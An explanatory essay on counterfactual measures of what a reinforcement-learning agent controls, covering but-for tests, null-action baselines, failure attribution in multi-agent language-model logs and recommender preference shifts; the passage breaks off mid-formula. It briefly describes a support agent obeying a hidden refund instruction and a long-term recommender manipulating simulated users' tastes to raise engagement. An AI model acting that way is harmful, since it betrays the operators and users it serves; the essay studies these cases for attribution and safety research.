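# Counterfactual measures of what an agent controls, and why simple versions credit it with almost everything

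## What a measure of an agent's influence compares

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. It adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Some changes in its surroundings come from its own actions, while others, such as another character walking past or a light switching on a timer, would have happened whatever it did. A counterfactual measure of influence is a rule for telling these apart. It compares what happened after the agent's action with what would have happened after a different action, and attributes the difference to the agent.

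The arithmetic is mostly easy. The difficulty is in specifying "a different action", because an agent usually has several alternatives, and the result can reverse depending on which one the measure uses.

### Why an agent needs the distinction

Many tasks give no reward until the agent has taken a long sequence of correct actions, which random behaviour seldom produces. One remedy is to give the agent an extra reward for discovering new ways to control its environment. Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) note in *Did I Do That?* that such methods had reached the best scores of their day on a standard set of Atari games. These methods have to detect what the agent controls. If they reward anything new on the screen, the agent gets as much for a flickering background as for opening a door.

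When a reward arrives after a hundred actions, the agent must also work out which of them led to it. Corcoll and Vicente (2020), in *Disentangling Causal Effects for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this gets easier if the agent reasons about the effects it can have, since a single effect, such as the ball being in the chest, can take many button presses. A standard agent never managed the hardest task in their grid world, which was to pick up a ball, put it in a chest and walk to a target. Their agent learned it in about 30 minutes, though only after a separate training phase in which it learned the effects.

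The same question applies to damage. An agent that loses health should change its behaviour only if a better move would have prevented the loss.

Predicting what follows an action is not enough to measure an agent's influence, because the prediction can include effects the action didn't cause. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, discuss a two-legged robot that learned, on flat ground, to predict what it would sense after each motor command. Gravity was always pulling on the robot, so its predictions included gravity's effects as if the commands had produced them. This hardly matters on Earth, but they point out that the robot would fail to keep its balance on Mars.

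Biologists faced the problem earlier. In 1950 Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt reversed the usual question about reflexes. They started from the outgoing motor command and asked what the nervous system does with the sensations that the command causes, according to their introduction, quoted in Hoffmann (2018). They named those sensations reafference. *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution* (Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer, 2021) defines the companion term, exafference, in its glossary as effects on the senses that are due to outside conditions. Von Holst gave the example of a tree branch. The same receptors in the skin and joints respond, for different reasons, when a person shakes the branch and when the person rests a hand on it while the wind shakes it.

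In his experiments with flies, a fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turned its body to compensate for the motion it saw. When the fly turned by itself in a stationary cylinder, the stripes crossed its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex did not occur. When its head was rotated by 180 degrees, so that its eyes had changed places, a fly that moved of its own accord overcorrected and began to spin. The later explanation, which Wilkins and Stathis summarise, is that the nervous system keeps a copy of each motor command, predicts the resulting sensation, and attributes any remainder to the outside world. With the eyes swapped, the predicted motion is in the wrong direction. Wilkins and Stathis then ask how an animal learns to predict only the sensations it causes itself, when it always senses them mixed with those caused by the outside world.

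Developmental psychologists call the infant's version contingency awareness. Watson (1966), in *The Development and Generalization of "Contingency Awareness" in Early Infancy*, opens with an imaginary creature that can receive rewards but cannot produce them. It would survive in a favorable environment but never learn to act for a reward. *Co-dependency of exchanged behaviors is a cue for agency attribution in 10-month-olds* describes an experiment in which Watson placed a toy above the cribs of two-month-olds and their head movements set it off. The infants began to move their heads more, and they cooed and smiled at the toy. A control group, whose toy moved independently of them, showed no comparable reaction.

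Researchers still dispute whether such infants understand that they are the cause. *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* reports an objection to similar experiments with limb movements, which is that a program with no model of cause and effect could show the same rise in activity. An infant could be sensitive to a contingency without comparing two possible courses of events, but a formal measure has to make that comparison.

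### States, actions and effects

The state is a full description of the environment at one moment. At each time step, the agent takes one action, and the environment then moves to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action given what the agent observes.

When measuring influence, it helps to split the state into objects. Corcoll and Vicente write the state as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of each thing in the world, and define the effect of a step as the next state minus the current one, *e* = *s*′ − *s*, entry by entry. Each effect is a change in one part of the environment, and is zero if that part stays the same. Agents that see only a screen can subtract successive images in the same way, but Corcoll and colleagues acknowledge that controlling some pixels does not necessarily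 mean controlling the object they depict.

Two situations in a small grid world are enough to make most measures disagree. The agent has five actions: left, right, up, down and stay. In the box state, a box is in the cell just left of the agent, and only "left" moves it, by one cell. A spider elsewhere on the grid steps left, right, up or down, each with probability 1/4. In the bomb state, a bomb explodes during this step, and the agent loses 1 health unless it moves right. Both states adapt examples from Corcoll and colleagues, whose spider turns or steps forward at random. The table lists the effects, with changes in position written as (horizontal, vertical).

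| Action | Change in agent's position (both states) | Change in box's position (box state) | Change in health (bomb state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| right | (+1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| up | (0, +1) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| down | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | −1 |
| stay | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The spider's step and the explosion have no place in the table because they do not depend on the row.

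### Controllable and controlled

An effect is controllable if some available action would have changed it. It is controlled if it is due to the action the agent actually took. Suppose the agent in the box state stays. The box does not move, and this zero effect is controllable because "left" would have made it (−1, 0). But few people would say that the agent controlled the box by standing next to it. If the agent goes left and the box slides, the effect is both controllable and controlled. The spider's step is neither controllable nor controlled, whatever the agent does.

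Controllability can be read from the table alone, but control takes further judgment, as the bomb state shows. Suppose the agent stays there too and loses a point of health. Corcoll and colleagues want a measure that counts this loss as controlled, because the agent could easily have avoided it. In each of the last two columns of the table, four actions share one outcome and one action gives another, and the agent took one of the four. The two cases differ only in a sign, yet intuitively the agent that stays is responsible for the lost health and not for the resting box. A measure that treats the five actions alike and depends only on the size of the differences between their outcomes cannot give both results. It would have to include something else, perhaps the fact that the box stayed as it was while the health did not, or a view about which actions one would ordinarily expect.

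### Two worlds, one of them observed

An intervention sets an agent's action from outside, regardless of what its policy would have chosen. The need for this is clearest when actions are chosen for reasons, because an action can then be correlated with an outcome it doesn't cause. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) uses the example of visits to the doctor. People who go to the doctor are often ill, so the probability of illness given a visit is high. Sending someone at random to the doctor does not make them ill, so the probability of illness given *do*(visit), the standard notation for an intervention, is just the ordinary probability of illness. Similarly, if an agent moves right only when it sees a bomb about to go off, moving right will be correlated with explosions in the data, even though it doesn't cause them. An intervention removes this correlation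 because the move no longer depends on whether the agent sees a bomb.

A counterfactual concerns a particular occasion that is already over. If the agent stayed, for example, we can ask what would have happened if it had gone left from that same state. We can answer a question about interventions by trying the action the next time the state comes up, but we can't answer a counterfactual this way because the environment has moved on. Nobody can observe the world in which the event did not happen, so someone has to imagine it. Corcoll and Vicente cite Holland's 1986 name for this, the fundamental problem of causal inference.

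Video games are a partial exception because an emulator can save the whole memory of a game, run one action, then restore the memory and run another. Corcoll and colleagues did this with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* to get correct answers for checking their method. A robot in a kitchen can't restore an earlier state, so it must rely on a model learned from what it has observed.

### The choices inside a measure

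To measure an agent's influence, one must first choose a baseline to compare the outcome of its action with. The baseline may be the outcome of any other action that makes a difference, or of one designated null action, usually "stay". It may also be a normal outcome, meaning what would usually happen in that state under some definition of "usually". Suppose an agent in the bomb state goes left and loses a point of health. It would have kept the point by moving right but lost it by staying, so the measure attributes the loss to going left if the baseline is moving right, but not if it is staying.

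The measure also needs a way to compare outcomes. It can simply check whether they differ, or it can subtract one from the other to get the size and direction of the change, so that pushing a box two cells counts for more than pushing it one. When chance affects the outcome, the measure has to compare the probability distributions that different actions produce. Some measures also calculate how much an observer could learn about the outcome from knowing the action. Empowerment is based on this idea and rates a state by how much an agent there could affect what happens next.

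The result depends just as much on what the comparison holds fixed. Suppose the agent stayed and the spider went up. In the imagined world where the agent went left, the spider might still go up, or it might choose its step afresh. Schulte and Poupart separate two corresponding questions with an example from sport. "What if I had taken a shot instead of making a pass?" asks only about the other action. A player who asks it in hindsight, knowing that the pass led to no goal, wants an answer that also takes into account how things turned out. In the hindsight reading, the spider's luck carries over into the imagined world, so its step is the same in both worlds and the agent gets no credit for it. If the spider chooses afresh, its two steps will differ three times out of four, and a careless measure will credit the agent with controlling the spider. Schulte and Poupart show that the data an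 agent gathers from its own experience can answer the question about the other action alone, while the hindsight question also requires a causal model.

A measure that covers more than one step has to assume something about the agent's later behaviour. Over one step, only "left" moves the box, but over two steps, staying and then going left moves it as far as going left and then staying. Whether the first "left" made a difference then depends on what the agent would have done next.

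An early definition from reinforcement learning settles all of these matters. *Investigating Contingency Awareness Using Atari 2600 Games* (Bellemare, Veness and Bowling, 2012) applies a term from psychology to pixels. Given the game's history so far, a pixel belongs to the "contingent regions" if its colour in the next observation would differ between some pair of actions. The baseline is any action at all, the yardstick is whether the colour differs, the history is fixed, and the horizon is one step. Because the games are deterministic and the emulator can save and restore them, the spider problem does not arise and the regions can be computed exactly.

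They also trained a predictor to find the regions without running every action. Across 51 games it classified 97 per cent of pixels correctly on average, but only about 40 per cent of the pixels it marked were contingent. They attributed the false positives to dividing the screen into blocks of five by five pixels, which blurs the edges but does little harm for tracking the player's character. For settings with chance, they replaced the test of difference with a test of whether the distance between probability distributions exceeded a threshold. No single threshold suited every game; *Space Invaders* worked best at 0.1, and *Beam Rider* needed 10.

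This definition does not include the action the agent took. It picks out what the agent could control, so it would mark the box's pixels at every step when the agent stood beside the box, even if the agent never pushed it.

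## Asking whether any other action would have changed the outcome

The natural way to repair the contingent regions of Bellemare and colleagues is to put the action that the agent took into the comparison. Corcoll and colleagues start from a definition that does so, though they go on to reject it. Write *e*(*a*) for the effect that an action *a* would have in the current state, and *A* for the set of available actions. When the agent takes *a*, its effect is controllable if

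∃ *ã* ∈ *A* : *e*(*ã*) ≠ *e*(*a*)

In words, at least one alternative action *ã* would have had a different effect. The test applies to each part of the environment separately, so an action can pass for the box and fail for a wall.

In the box state, only going left moves the box. It passes the test because any other action would have left the box where it was, and the other four actions pass because going left would have moved it. All five therefore get credit for the box.

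The test gives the agent even more credit for its own position. The five actions leave the agent in five different cells, so it earns credit for where it ends up even when it stands still. An agent in a game can nearly always move somewhere. This largely explains the warning from Corcoll and colleagues that an agent rewarded for passing this test would collect a reward for almost every action in every state.

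### All of the actions or none of them

As with the box, the test credits either every action or no action for any given state and object in a deterministic environment.

To see why, suppose first that all the actions have the same effect on the object. Then no alternative would have changed the outcome, and no action gets credit. Now suppose that two actions, *b* and *c*, have different effects. The effect of any action *a* cannot equal both *e*(*b*) and *e*(*c*), so at least one of *b* and *c* would have changed the outcome if the agent had taken it instead of *a*. Every action therefore gets credit.

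The formula includes *a*, but whether it credits the agent with an object depends only on the state and the object. Adding the actual action to the definition therefore does not improve on the contingent regions.

The proof relies on choosing the alternative separately for each action, so the test compares going left with staying, and staying with going left. The proof fails if the alternative is fixed. For example, if we always compare with staying, only going left gets credit for the box.

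The proof also needs an exact notion of "different". It still works when outcomes are random, because we can compare the probability distributions over outcomes that the actions lead to. But it fails if we ignore small differences. Suppose three actions push a box by 0, 1 and 2 cells, and we ignore differences of less than 1.5 cells. The first and third actions get credit because their results are 2 cells apart, while the second gets none because its result is only 1 cell from each of the others. This is hardly an improvement, because it gives credit to an agent that left the box alone but not to one that pushed it 1 cell.

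### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers call this kind of reasoning the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius, 2021) adopts the test for robots. The paper considers the alternative of comparing the outcome with what would normally happen, but identifies two obstacles. What is normal depends on how everything else in the world behaves, which can be difficult to compute. The comparison also requires a world in which the agent doesn't interfere, and some agents have no action that amounts to not interfering.

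Seitzer and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that is close to an object and moves away from it. A different action would have shifted the object, so moving away counts as a cause of the object's position, as does every other action the arm could take. They conclude that the test can show only whether the agent has influence in its current state, not which individual actions are causes.

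They also prove that if an object's next state depends on the action under one policy, it does so under every policy that gives each action some chance. A cautious agent and a reckless one with such policies therefore get the same answer in the same state.

This suits their purpose. A robot learning to handle an object spends most of its early training nowhere near it, so it helps to recognise the rare moments when the robot could affect the object. Seitzer and colleagues built a graded measure of this, causal action influence (CAI). Such a measure is misleading when used to judge what the robot did.

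A stricter reading of the but-for test does distinguish between actions. Seitzer and colleagues describe a cause as a necessary condition for the outcome. This could mean that *every* alternative action would have changed the outcome, although their robot example requires only one that would. A third version could measure the share of alternatives that would have changed it. The table applies all three versions to the box and bomb states.

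| Action and effect | At least one alternative differs | Every alternative differs | Share of alternatives that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, box moves | yes | yes | 4/4 |
| stay, box does not move | yes | no | 1/4 |
| stay, health lost | yes | no | 1/4 |
| right, health kept | yes | yes | 4/4 |

The strict version correctly gives staying no credit for a box that stays where it is. But it also doesn't hold the agent responsible for the health it loses by staying beside the bomb, because going left would have lost the same amount. And if the game had two buttons that both pushed the box left, neither would get credit for pushing it, because the other would have done the same. Counting the alternatives that would have changed the outcome gives partial credit but ranks the cases in the same order, and it still cannot distinguish the lost health from the resting box.

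### The plant that nobody watered

Philosophers run into the same over-attribution when they ask whether a failure to act can cause anything. Suppose a neighbour promises to water a plant while its owner is away but doesn't, and the plant dies. The plant would have lived if the neighbour had watered it, so the neighbour's omission passes the but-for test. But so does the omission of the postman, and of every stranger who could have watered it.

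Sarah McGrath (2005) presented this as a dilemma: either omissions never cause anything, or there is far more causation by omission than common sense allows. Helen Beebee (2004) accepted the first option. But that implies that the neighbour didn't cause the plant's death either, and most people would say that the neighbour did. McGrath's own solution appeals to what would normally have prevented the death.

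David Lewis defended the opposite reply, that the stranger's omission is one of the causes, and we don't mention it because doing so would be irrelevant or misleading. Corcoll and colleagues give an example of how people often leave out causes: they blame a forest fire on the lightning and not on the oxygen or the wood, although the fire needed all three. If Lewis is right, the but-for test gives true answers, and they make us uncomfortable only because we wouldn't normally mention such causes.

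This may well be the right account of causation, but it doesn't help much in designing a measure. A speaker works out the causes and then chooses which to mention, but a program that turns influence into reward has no second step. If staying is a cause of the box's position, the measure returns a 1 for staying, and the program adds it to the agent's reward. The designer could add the second step by writing a rule for how people choose which causes to mention. But then that rule, rather than the but-for test, would distinguish pushing the box from standing next to it.

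### Which step made the run fail

Developers of language-model agents have had to write such rules. In these systems, several agents that can use tools such as web search take turns working on a task and log their steps. When the task fails, the developer wants to know which step to fix.

The usual definition is a but-for test. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) writes *Z* = 1 for a run that fails and *Z* = 0 for one that succeeds. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ(*i*) be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected the action at step *i* and let the agents carry on. Step *i* is a decisive error if τ(*i*) succeeds. More than one step can meet this condition, so the definition adds that the decisive step is the earliest one that does:

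*i*\* = min { *i* : *Z*(τ(*i*)) = 0 }

Without some rule of this kind, several steps in a log would often qualify as the cause of the failure. An agent might misread the question at step 3, skip a check at step 8 that would have exposed the misreading, and submit the wrong answer at step 15. Correcting any of the three could save the run. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system that examines failed web searches, instructs its judge model to choose the step that set the wrong course, even if the agent had later chances to correct it. The instructions include the caveat that almost every failed run could have been rescued later.

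Taken literally, the earliest-step rule would make the first step decisive in almost every failure, because some action at step 1, such as writing a note that warns the other agents about every later pitfall, would probably have saved the run. Annotators avoid this result because the definition is about correcting an action, and one only corrects a mistake. They have already narrowed the candidates by judging what the agent ought to have done, much as we single out the neighbour who promised to water the plant from all the people who didn't water it.

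*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the opposite rule, picking the *latest* step at which choosing again detectably changes the probability of failure. The method needs no correct action to compare with. It returns to a step, lets the same model choose again, runs the agents forward many times and estimates how much the probability of failure changes. The rule is needed because going back to an early step also means choosing again at every later one. An early step that had nothing to do with the failure will therefore seem to matter, because the agents get another chance at the step that did.

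He illustrates the problem with a customer-support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it follows mechanically from the decision before it, so the decision is the step to fix. The earliest and latest rules may well pick the same step here, but they differ in the example of the misread question, where the first mistake is at step 3 and a fresh choice at step 8 might still have made the run succeed.

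Neither rule works well when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose a run fails only if steps 1 and 2 both go wrong, and each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when the model chooses again. In the observed run, both went wrong. Choosing again at step 1 alone lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7, and the same holds for step 2. Choosing again at both steps lowers it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, a total effect of 0.91, which is less than 1.4, the sum of the separate effects.

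The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, removes the double counting by averaging each step's contribution over the possible orders in which the steps could be held to what was observed. If step 2 is already held to its mistake, holding step 1 to its own mistake raises the probability of failure by 0.7. If step 2 is still open, holding step 1 to its mistake raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, an increase of 0.21. The average is 0.455 for each step, and the two shares add up to 0.91. In a synthetic test with that total, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45, with about zero for a third step that played no part. This confirms the arithmetic on a constructed example, but is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the messy logs of real agents.

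### How well the step can be found

The first benchmark for the task, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs, in each of which experts marked one decisive step. By Shah's account, language models that read the logs identified this step with a best accuracy of about 14 per cent. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best published results since then are 52 per cent for runs of automatically generated teams and 28 per cent for runs of hand-built ones. Always naming the first step would score 16 per cent on the automatically generated teams, and always naming the last would score 12 per cent on the hand-built ones. Accuracy has therefore clearly improved, from a level close to what these fixed guesses achieve without reading the log.

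Some of the labels don't describe anything that happened at the marked step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed failures of agents that handle airline and retail customers by changing records in a database. They looked for the first change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the correct final database, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11 per cent). In most of the others, the agent stopped while it could still have reached the goal. These failures are omissions, and as with the plant, no moment stands out as the one when things went wrong. By convention, the benchmark's label for such a run marks the point where the agent stopped.

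The convention has a large effect on the scores. In sets of runs where most failures are omissions, always naming the last step is right 67 to 96 per cent of the time, but on failures with a decisive step that replay could confirm, it is little better than chance. When Naagarajan and Streif told a judge model about the convention, its accuracy rose from 41 to 85 per cent on one set of airline runs and from 5 to 31 per cent on another. Much of the apparent inability to read logs was therefore a difference in the definition of "decisive". The share of omissions varies widely, though. On a telecom benchmark with a different agent, 87 per cent of failures had a confirmed decisive step.

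Human experts also disagree about which steps contribute to a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every step that contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16 per cent were marked by all three and 56 per cent by only one. One expert might expect the agents to search the web first, for example, while another accepts starting with code. Some of the disagreement may only reflect how readily each expert marked steps, since there was no limit on the number. Still, the paper makes a good case against scoring a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from a single official one. Most models did far better than random guessing when they were scored on ranking the steps by how many experts had marked them.

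Even when people agree on which step to blame, that step may have made no difference. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) checks this by continuing failed runs from intermediate points and measuring the chance of success. That chance did not drop at 9 of the 12 tested steps that a model had blamed, or at 5 of the 10 that a human had blamed. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a visible mistake is often not what made the run fail. Judges based on GPT-6 also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. Almost any log contains a step the agent could have done better, so a judge that looks for one will usually find it.

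Another response is to create failures whose cause is known in advance. *AgenTracer* generates labels partly by replaying failed runs and partly by planting errors, and a fairly small model trained on them did better on Who&When than much larger ones. *Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, a method that produced 12,326 failed runs with known labels. This compares the error with one alternative, the action from the successful run, instead of with anything that might have helped. Each failure therefore has a definite cause, although planted errors may not resemble the ones that agents make by themselves.

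## Doing nothing, or being absent, as the comparison

The but-for test credits every action or none because the alternative can change with the action under test. One way out is to fix a single alternative in advance, and the obvious candidate is to do nothing. Wilkins and Stathis define influence in this way. The designer picks one of the agent's actions as the null action, written here as ∅. Let *X*′(*a*) be what the agent would observe next if it took action *a*. When the agent's current observation is *x*, the self-caused effect of *a* is

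δ(*a* | *x*) = E[*X*′(*a*) | *x*] − E[*X*′(∅) | *x*]

where E stands for the expected value, an average over everything that depends on chance. The result has a size and a direction for each part of the observation. Whatever change would follow the null action is the external effect, and the two effects add up to the total change that the agent should expect.

Their example is an agent that tries to step into a cell that may be occupied. If the cell is free, stepping forward has a self-caused effect of 1 on the agent's position, and if it is occupied, the effect is 0. Averaging over all situations would give how often the cell is free, which is wrong in both cases. They therefore calculate the effect separately for each observation.

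The measure depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. Wilkins and Stathis suggest the action that uses the least energy, ideally none, or, in a video game, no input from the player. The designer has to specify this action because the method doesn't find it.

### Learning to subtract inaction

A single neural network, *f*(*x*, *a*), learns to predict how the observation *x* will change when the agent takes action *a*. After the agent acts, the algorithm records the actual change, *x*′ − *x*. It runs the network on the null action to estimate the external effect, *f*(*x*, ∅), then subtracts this from the prediction for the actual action to estimate the self-caused effect, *f*(*x*, *a*) − *f*(*x*, ∅). It adjusts the network to reduce the squared error between the sum of the two estimates and the recorded change.

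But *f*(*x*, ∅) cancels out of that sum and leaves *f*(*x*, *a*), so the network is trained like any other that predicts the next observation. The separation comes entirely from running the network a second time with the null action. This second prediction depends on the agent's experience of doing nothing, so in a state where the agent has always acted, the network has to extrapolate from other states.

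The split also rests on the assumption, called parallel trends, that for a given observation the external effect is the same whichever action the agent takes. The subtraction works without this assumption, but interpreting *f*(*x*, ∅) as what the environment contributed when the agent did something else requires it. For example, if a gust of wind is about to blow a sheet of paper off a desk and the agent closes the window, the paper stays where it is. The measure attributes a movement off the desk to the wind and a movement back to the agent, which add up to the correct total even though neither happened.

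Wilkins and Stathis tested the method in three simulated environments. In Cartpole, a pole is balanced on a cart that the agent can push left or right along a track. Applying no force is the null action. The network correctly attributed gravity's pull on the pole to the environment, whereas the two-legged robot's predictions had included the effect of gravity. The network also attributed to the environment any speed left over from the agent's earlier pushes, because the definition covers only one step. Extending the definition to several steps raises the question of how long the imagined agent keeps doing nothing.

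Freeway is an Atari game in which a chicken crosses a road full of cars. The network received only images, and it separated the chicken's movement, which it placed in the self-caused effect, from the cars' movement, which it placed in the external one. The third environment, Artificial Ape, imitates experiments in which neuroscientists placed a restrained ape on a rotating platform and found that neurons in its balance system distinguished its own head movements from the platform's. The simulated agent turns its view left or right while cubes move around it and the platform turns at random. In one example, the agent and the platform turned in opposite directions, so the view hardly changed, but the network still recovered both rotations. Wilkins and Stathis had made this easier by colouring the platform to show which way it was about to turn.

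The paper shows all three results only as figures. For Cartpole it plots the estimated and true effects over time, and for the other two it shows pictures of single moments. It gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how often the separation fails or whether another method would do better.

### Both states again

In the box and bomb states, the natural null action is "stay". The table shows the self-caused effects after subtracting what would happen if the agent stayed.

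| Action | Effect on the box's position (box state) | Effect on health (bomb state) |
|---|---|---|
| left | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| right | (0, 0) | +1 |
| up | (0, 0) | 0 |
| down | (0, 0) | 0 |
| stay | (0, 0) | 0 |

The box column is what one would want, with credit for the push alone. The agent's own position also stops being a source of constant credit, because standing still now counts as zero. The spider drops out too, since its average step is (0, 0) whatever the agent does. (Averages can hide real influence, though. An action that made the spider jump two cells in a random direction instead of one would get no credit, because those jumps also average to zero.)

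The health column is odder. Moving right gets credit for a gain of 1, although the agent's health doesn't change, because the agent would otherwise have lost a point. Staying gets zero in every state because the definition subtracts the null action's result from itself. It therefore attributes neither the box remaining at rest nor the lost health to staying.

### The dispute over doing nothing

Corcoll and Vicente had already rejected the null action as a baseline. They argued that an agent that does nothing while an enemy moves towards it affects its own life. Corcoll and colleagues repeated the objection with the bomb example, arguing that even doing nothing has an effect.

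Wilkins and Stathis, answering the earlier of the two papers, call this a conceptual oversight. They accept that the observation changes when the agent does nothing, but attribute the change to the environment. By their definition, the causal graph has no arrow from the action to the observation when the agent takes the null action.

This reply settles the matter by stipulation. In a standard causal graph, an arrow runs from the action to the agent's health if the health depends on the action at all. In the bomb state it does, and the arrow remains even when the agent stays. Wilkins and Stathis are free to define the self-caused effect as they do, but their definition can't show that Corcoll and Vicente were wrong about something else.

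The two sides define different quantities. If *h*(*a*) is the change in health after action *a*, Wilkins and Stathis calculate *h*(*a*) − *h*(stay), which is the agent's effect on health compared with what would have happened without the agent. Their opponents want to measure what the agent could have avoided. In the bomb example, *h*(*a*) − *h*(right) would measure this, though the opponents don't use that formula. Staying scores 0 on the first measure and −1 on the second, while moving right scores +1 and 0.

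The gap between the two actions is 1 on both measures, because subtracting the same number from every action leaves the differences unchanged. An agent that picks the action with the best effect on its health will therefore move right under either definition. The definitions differ only in where they put zero. This matters when a program treats zero as special, for example to mark the parts of the screen that the agent controlled, or to decide whether to hold the agent responsible for a loss.

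For some purposes, inaction is clearly the right baseline. If someone knocks into a robot and it tilts, the robot needs to measure how much of the tilt its own motor command caused, and whether it could have dodged is irrelevant. Inaction also suits an agent working out which pixels are its body. But it is a bad baseline for a system whose job is to step in. If the null action for a car's automatic brake is not braking, the measure would count the crashes the brake prevented and the times it braked for no reason, but every crash it failed to prevent would score zero.

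The same thing happens with the plant that nobody watered. If not watering is the null action, the neighbour who promised to water it scores zero, as the postman does. This is in effect Beebee's position that omissions never cause anything, and it has the same drawback. Penalties for side effects often compare an agent with one that does nothing, and some definitions of harm rely on a default action, so they have this problem too.

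### A null action that changes everything

Staying put in a grid world leaves most things as they were, but other null actions don't. If the null action for a drone hovering well above the ground is to cut the motors, the drone would fall about 5 metres within a second. The table gives the change in height over that second for five commands, and each command's effect on height when compared with two choices of null action.

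| Command | Change in height | Effect if the null action is "cut motors" | Effect if the null action is "hold position" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cut motors | −5 m | 0 | −5 m |
| hold position | 0 | +5 m | 0 |
| turn the camera while holding | 0 | +5 m | 0 |
| sink by 1 m | −1 m | +4 m | −1 m |
| climb by 1 m | +1 m | +6 m | +1 m |

With "cut motors" as the null action, the drone gets credit for 5 metres of height when it turns its camera and 4 metres when it sinks. This is partly right, because the motors are keeping it in the air. But every command except "cut motors" gets credit for the drone's height, almost as under the but-for test, and the difference between climbing and sinking is small compared with the constant added to both.

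"Hold position" gives more sensible numbers, but it also treats a drone that hovers in the path of a helicopter as having no effect, which is the bomb problem again. Wilkins and Stathis's two suggestions for finding the null action give different answers here. The command that uses the least energy is to cut the motors, whereas a drone with an autopilot holds its position when it receives no input. The designer has to choose between them, and the choice depends on what the designer thinks the drone ought to do without instructions.

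### When no action is neutral

Unlike the drone, which has at least two candidates for a null action, a recommender system has none. It chooses the list of videos or articles that a user sees, and the user's tastes change partly in response. Measuring how far the system has changed those tastes requires knowing how they would have changed without it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) asks "relative to what?" and answers by assuming that an inaction policy exists, which takes a null action at every step. A person's reward function (what the person values) may drift over time even under this policy, and the paper calls that drift natural. A system influences the person if it makes any possible course of the reward function more or less likely than it would be under inaction. This definition is clear when there is an inaction policy, but a recommender has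 no obvious one, because it has to show something, and showing an empty page would amount to removing the recommender.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, look for a substitute baseline. Their ideal is a user who knows about all the available content and can take it in without a short, biased list. No such user exists, so they approximate one with a recommender that picks items at random, and call the resulting changes natural preference shifts. They also use the user's initial preferences as a second baseline, which they describe as very crude.

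They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers, *u*, and each item as another list, *x*, so that the user's engagement with the item is the product *u* · *x*. To measure how far a recommender has shifted a user, they take the items the user chose and calculate engagement twice, once with the preferences the user developed under the recommender and once with the baseline preferences. If the items suit the first set of preferences much better than the second, the recommender has probably changed the user to fit what it shows.

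They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe the preferences of real ones. They compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises engagement at each step, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximise it over a long period. They also trained a version of the second recommender with a penalty for moving away from the two baselines. The table gives the total engagement with the chosen items, judged by each set of preferences.

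| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| those the user developed | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| those the user had at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| those the user would have developed with random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by moving its users to one region where their choices were easy to predict. What it showed them had negative value by either baseline. The penalty largely fixed this, but it also reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though it is about 30 per cent.

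But neither baseline amounts to doing nothing. The random recommender also shifted the simulated users' preferences, in the opposite direction from the other two recommenders. A random list still depends on what somebody chose to put in the catalogue. Using the starting preferences as the baseline avoids this problem but counts every later change as a deviation, including changes that would have happened without any recommender. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system applying this baseline literally would try to stop people from ever changing their minds.

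They call the baselines "safe shifts", meaning changes that a designer is willing to trust, and treat a large departure from them as a reason to investigate. They don't claim to have found a neutral point. This use of a baseline is more modest than dividing effects between the agent and the world, and it can still work if the baseline is somewhat arbitrary. Both baselines rank the three recommenders in the same order, which is reassuring, but this was a single simulation in which they had deliberately made manipulation profitable. The two baselines could well disagree elsewhere.

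### Leaving an object out of the prediction

Carroll and colleagues describe the random recommender as an approximation to having no recommender. This suggests comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent, or some other object, had been absent, rather than if the agent had taken a different action.

A first step is to ask which objects can be ignored. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) begins with three objects on a line: a pusher at position 49, a block at 50 and an obstacle at 20. The pusher moves two units to the right, so the block ends up at 52. Under the but-for test, the obstacle's position is a cause of this, because an obstacle directly in front of the block would have stopped it. The same would be true of an obstacle 3 million metres away, and of every other object in the room.

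Their remedy is to divide the possible states into regions and to list, for each region, the objects one needs to know about in order to predict the outcome. When the obstacle is out of the way, the pusher's position is enough. An object counts as a cause only if it is on the list for the region that contains the actual state. Many divisions would give correct predictions, including one that lists everything everywhere, so the definition selects the division with the smallest total

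Σ*ₖ* |*Iₖ*| |*bₖ*|

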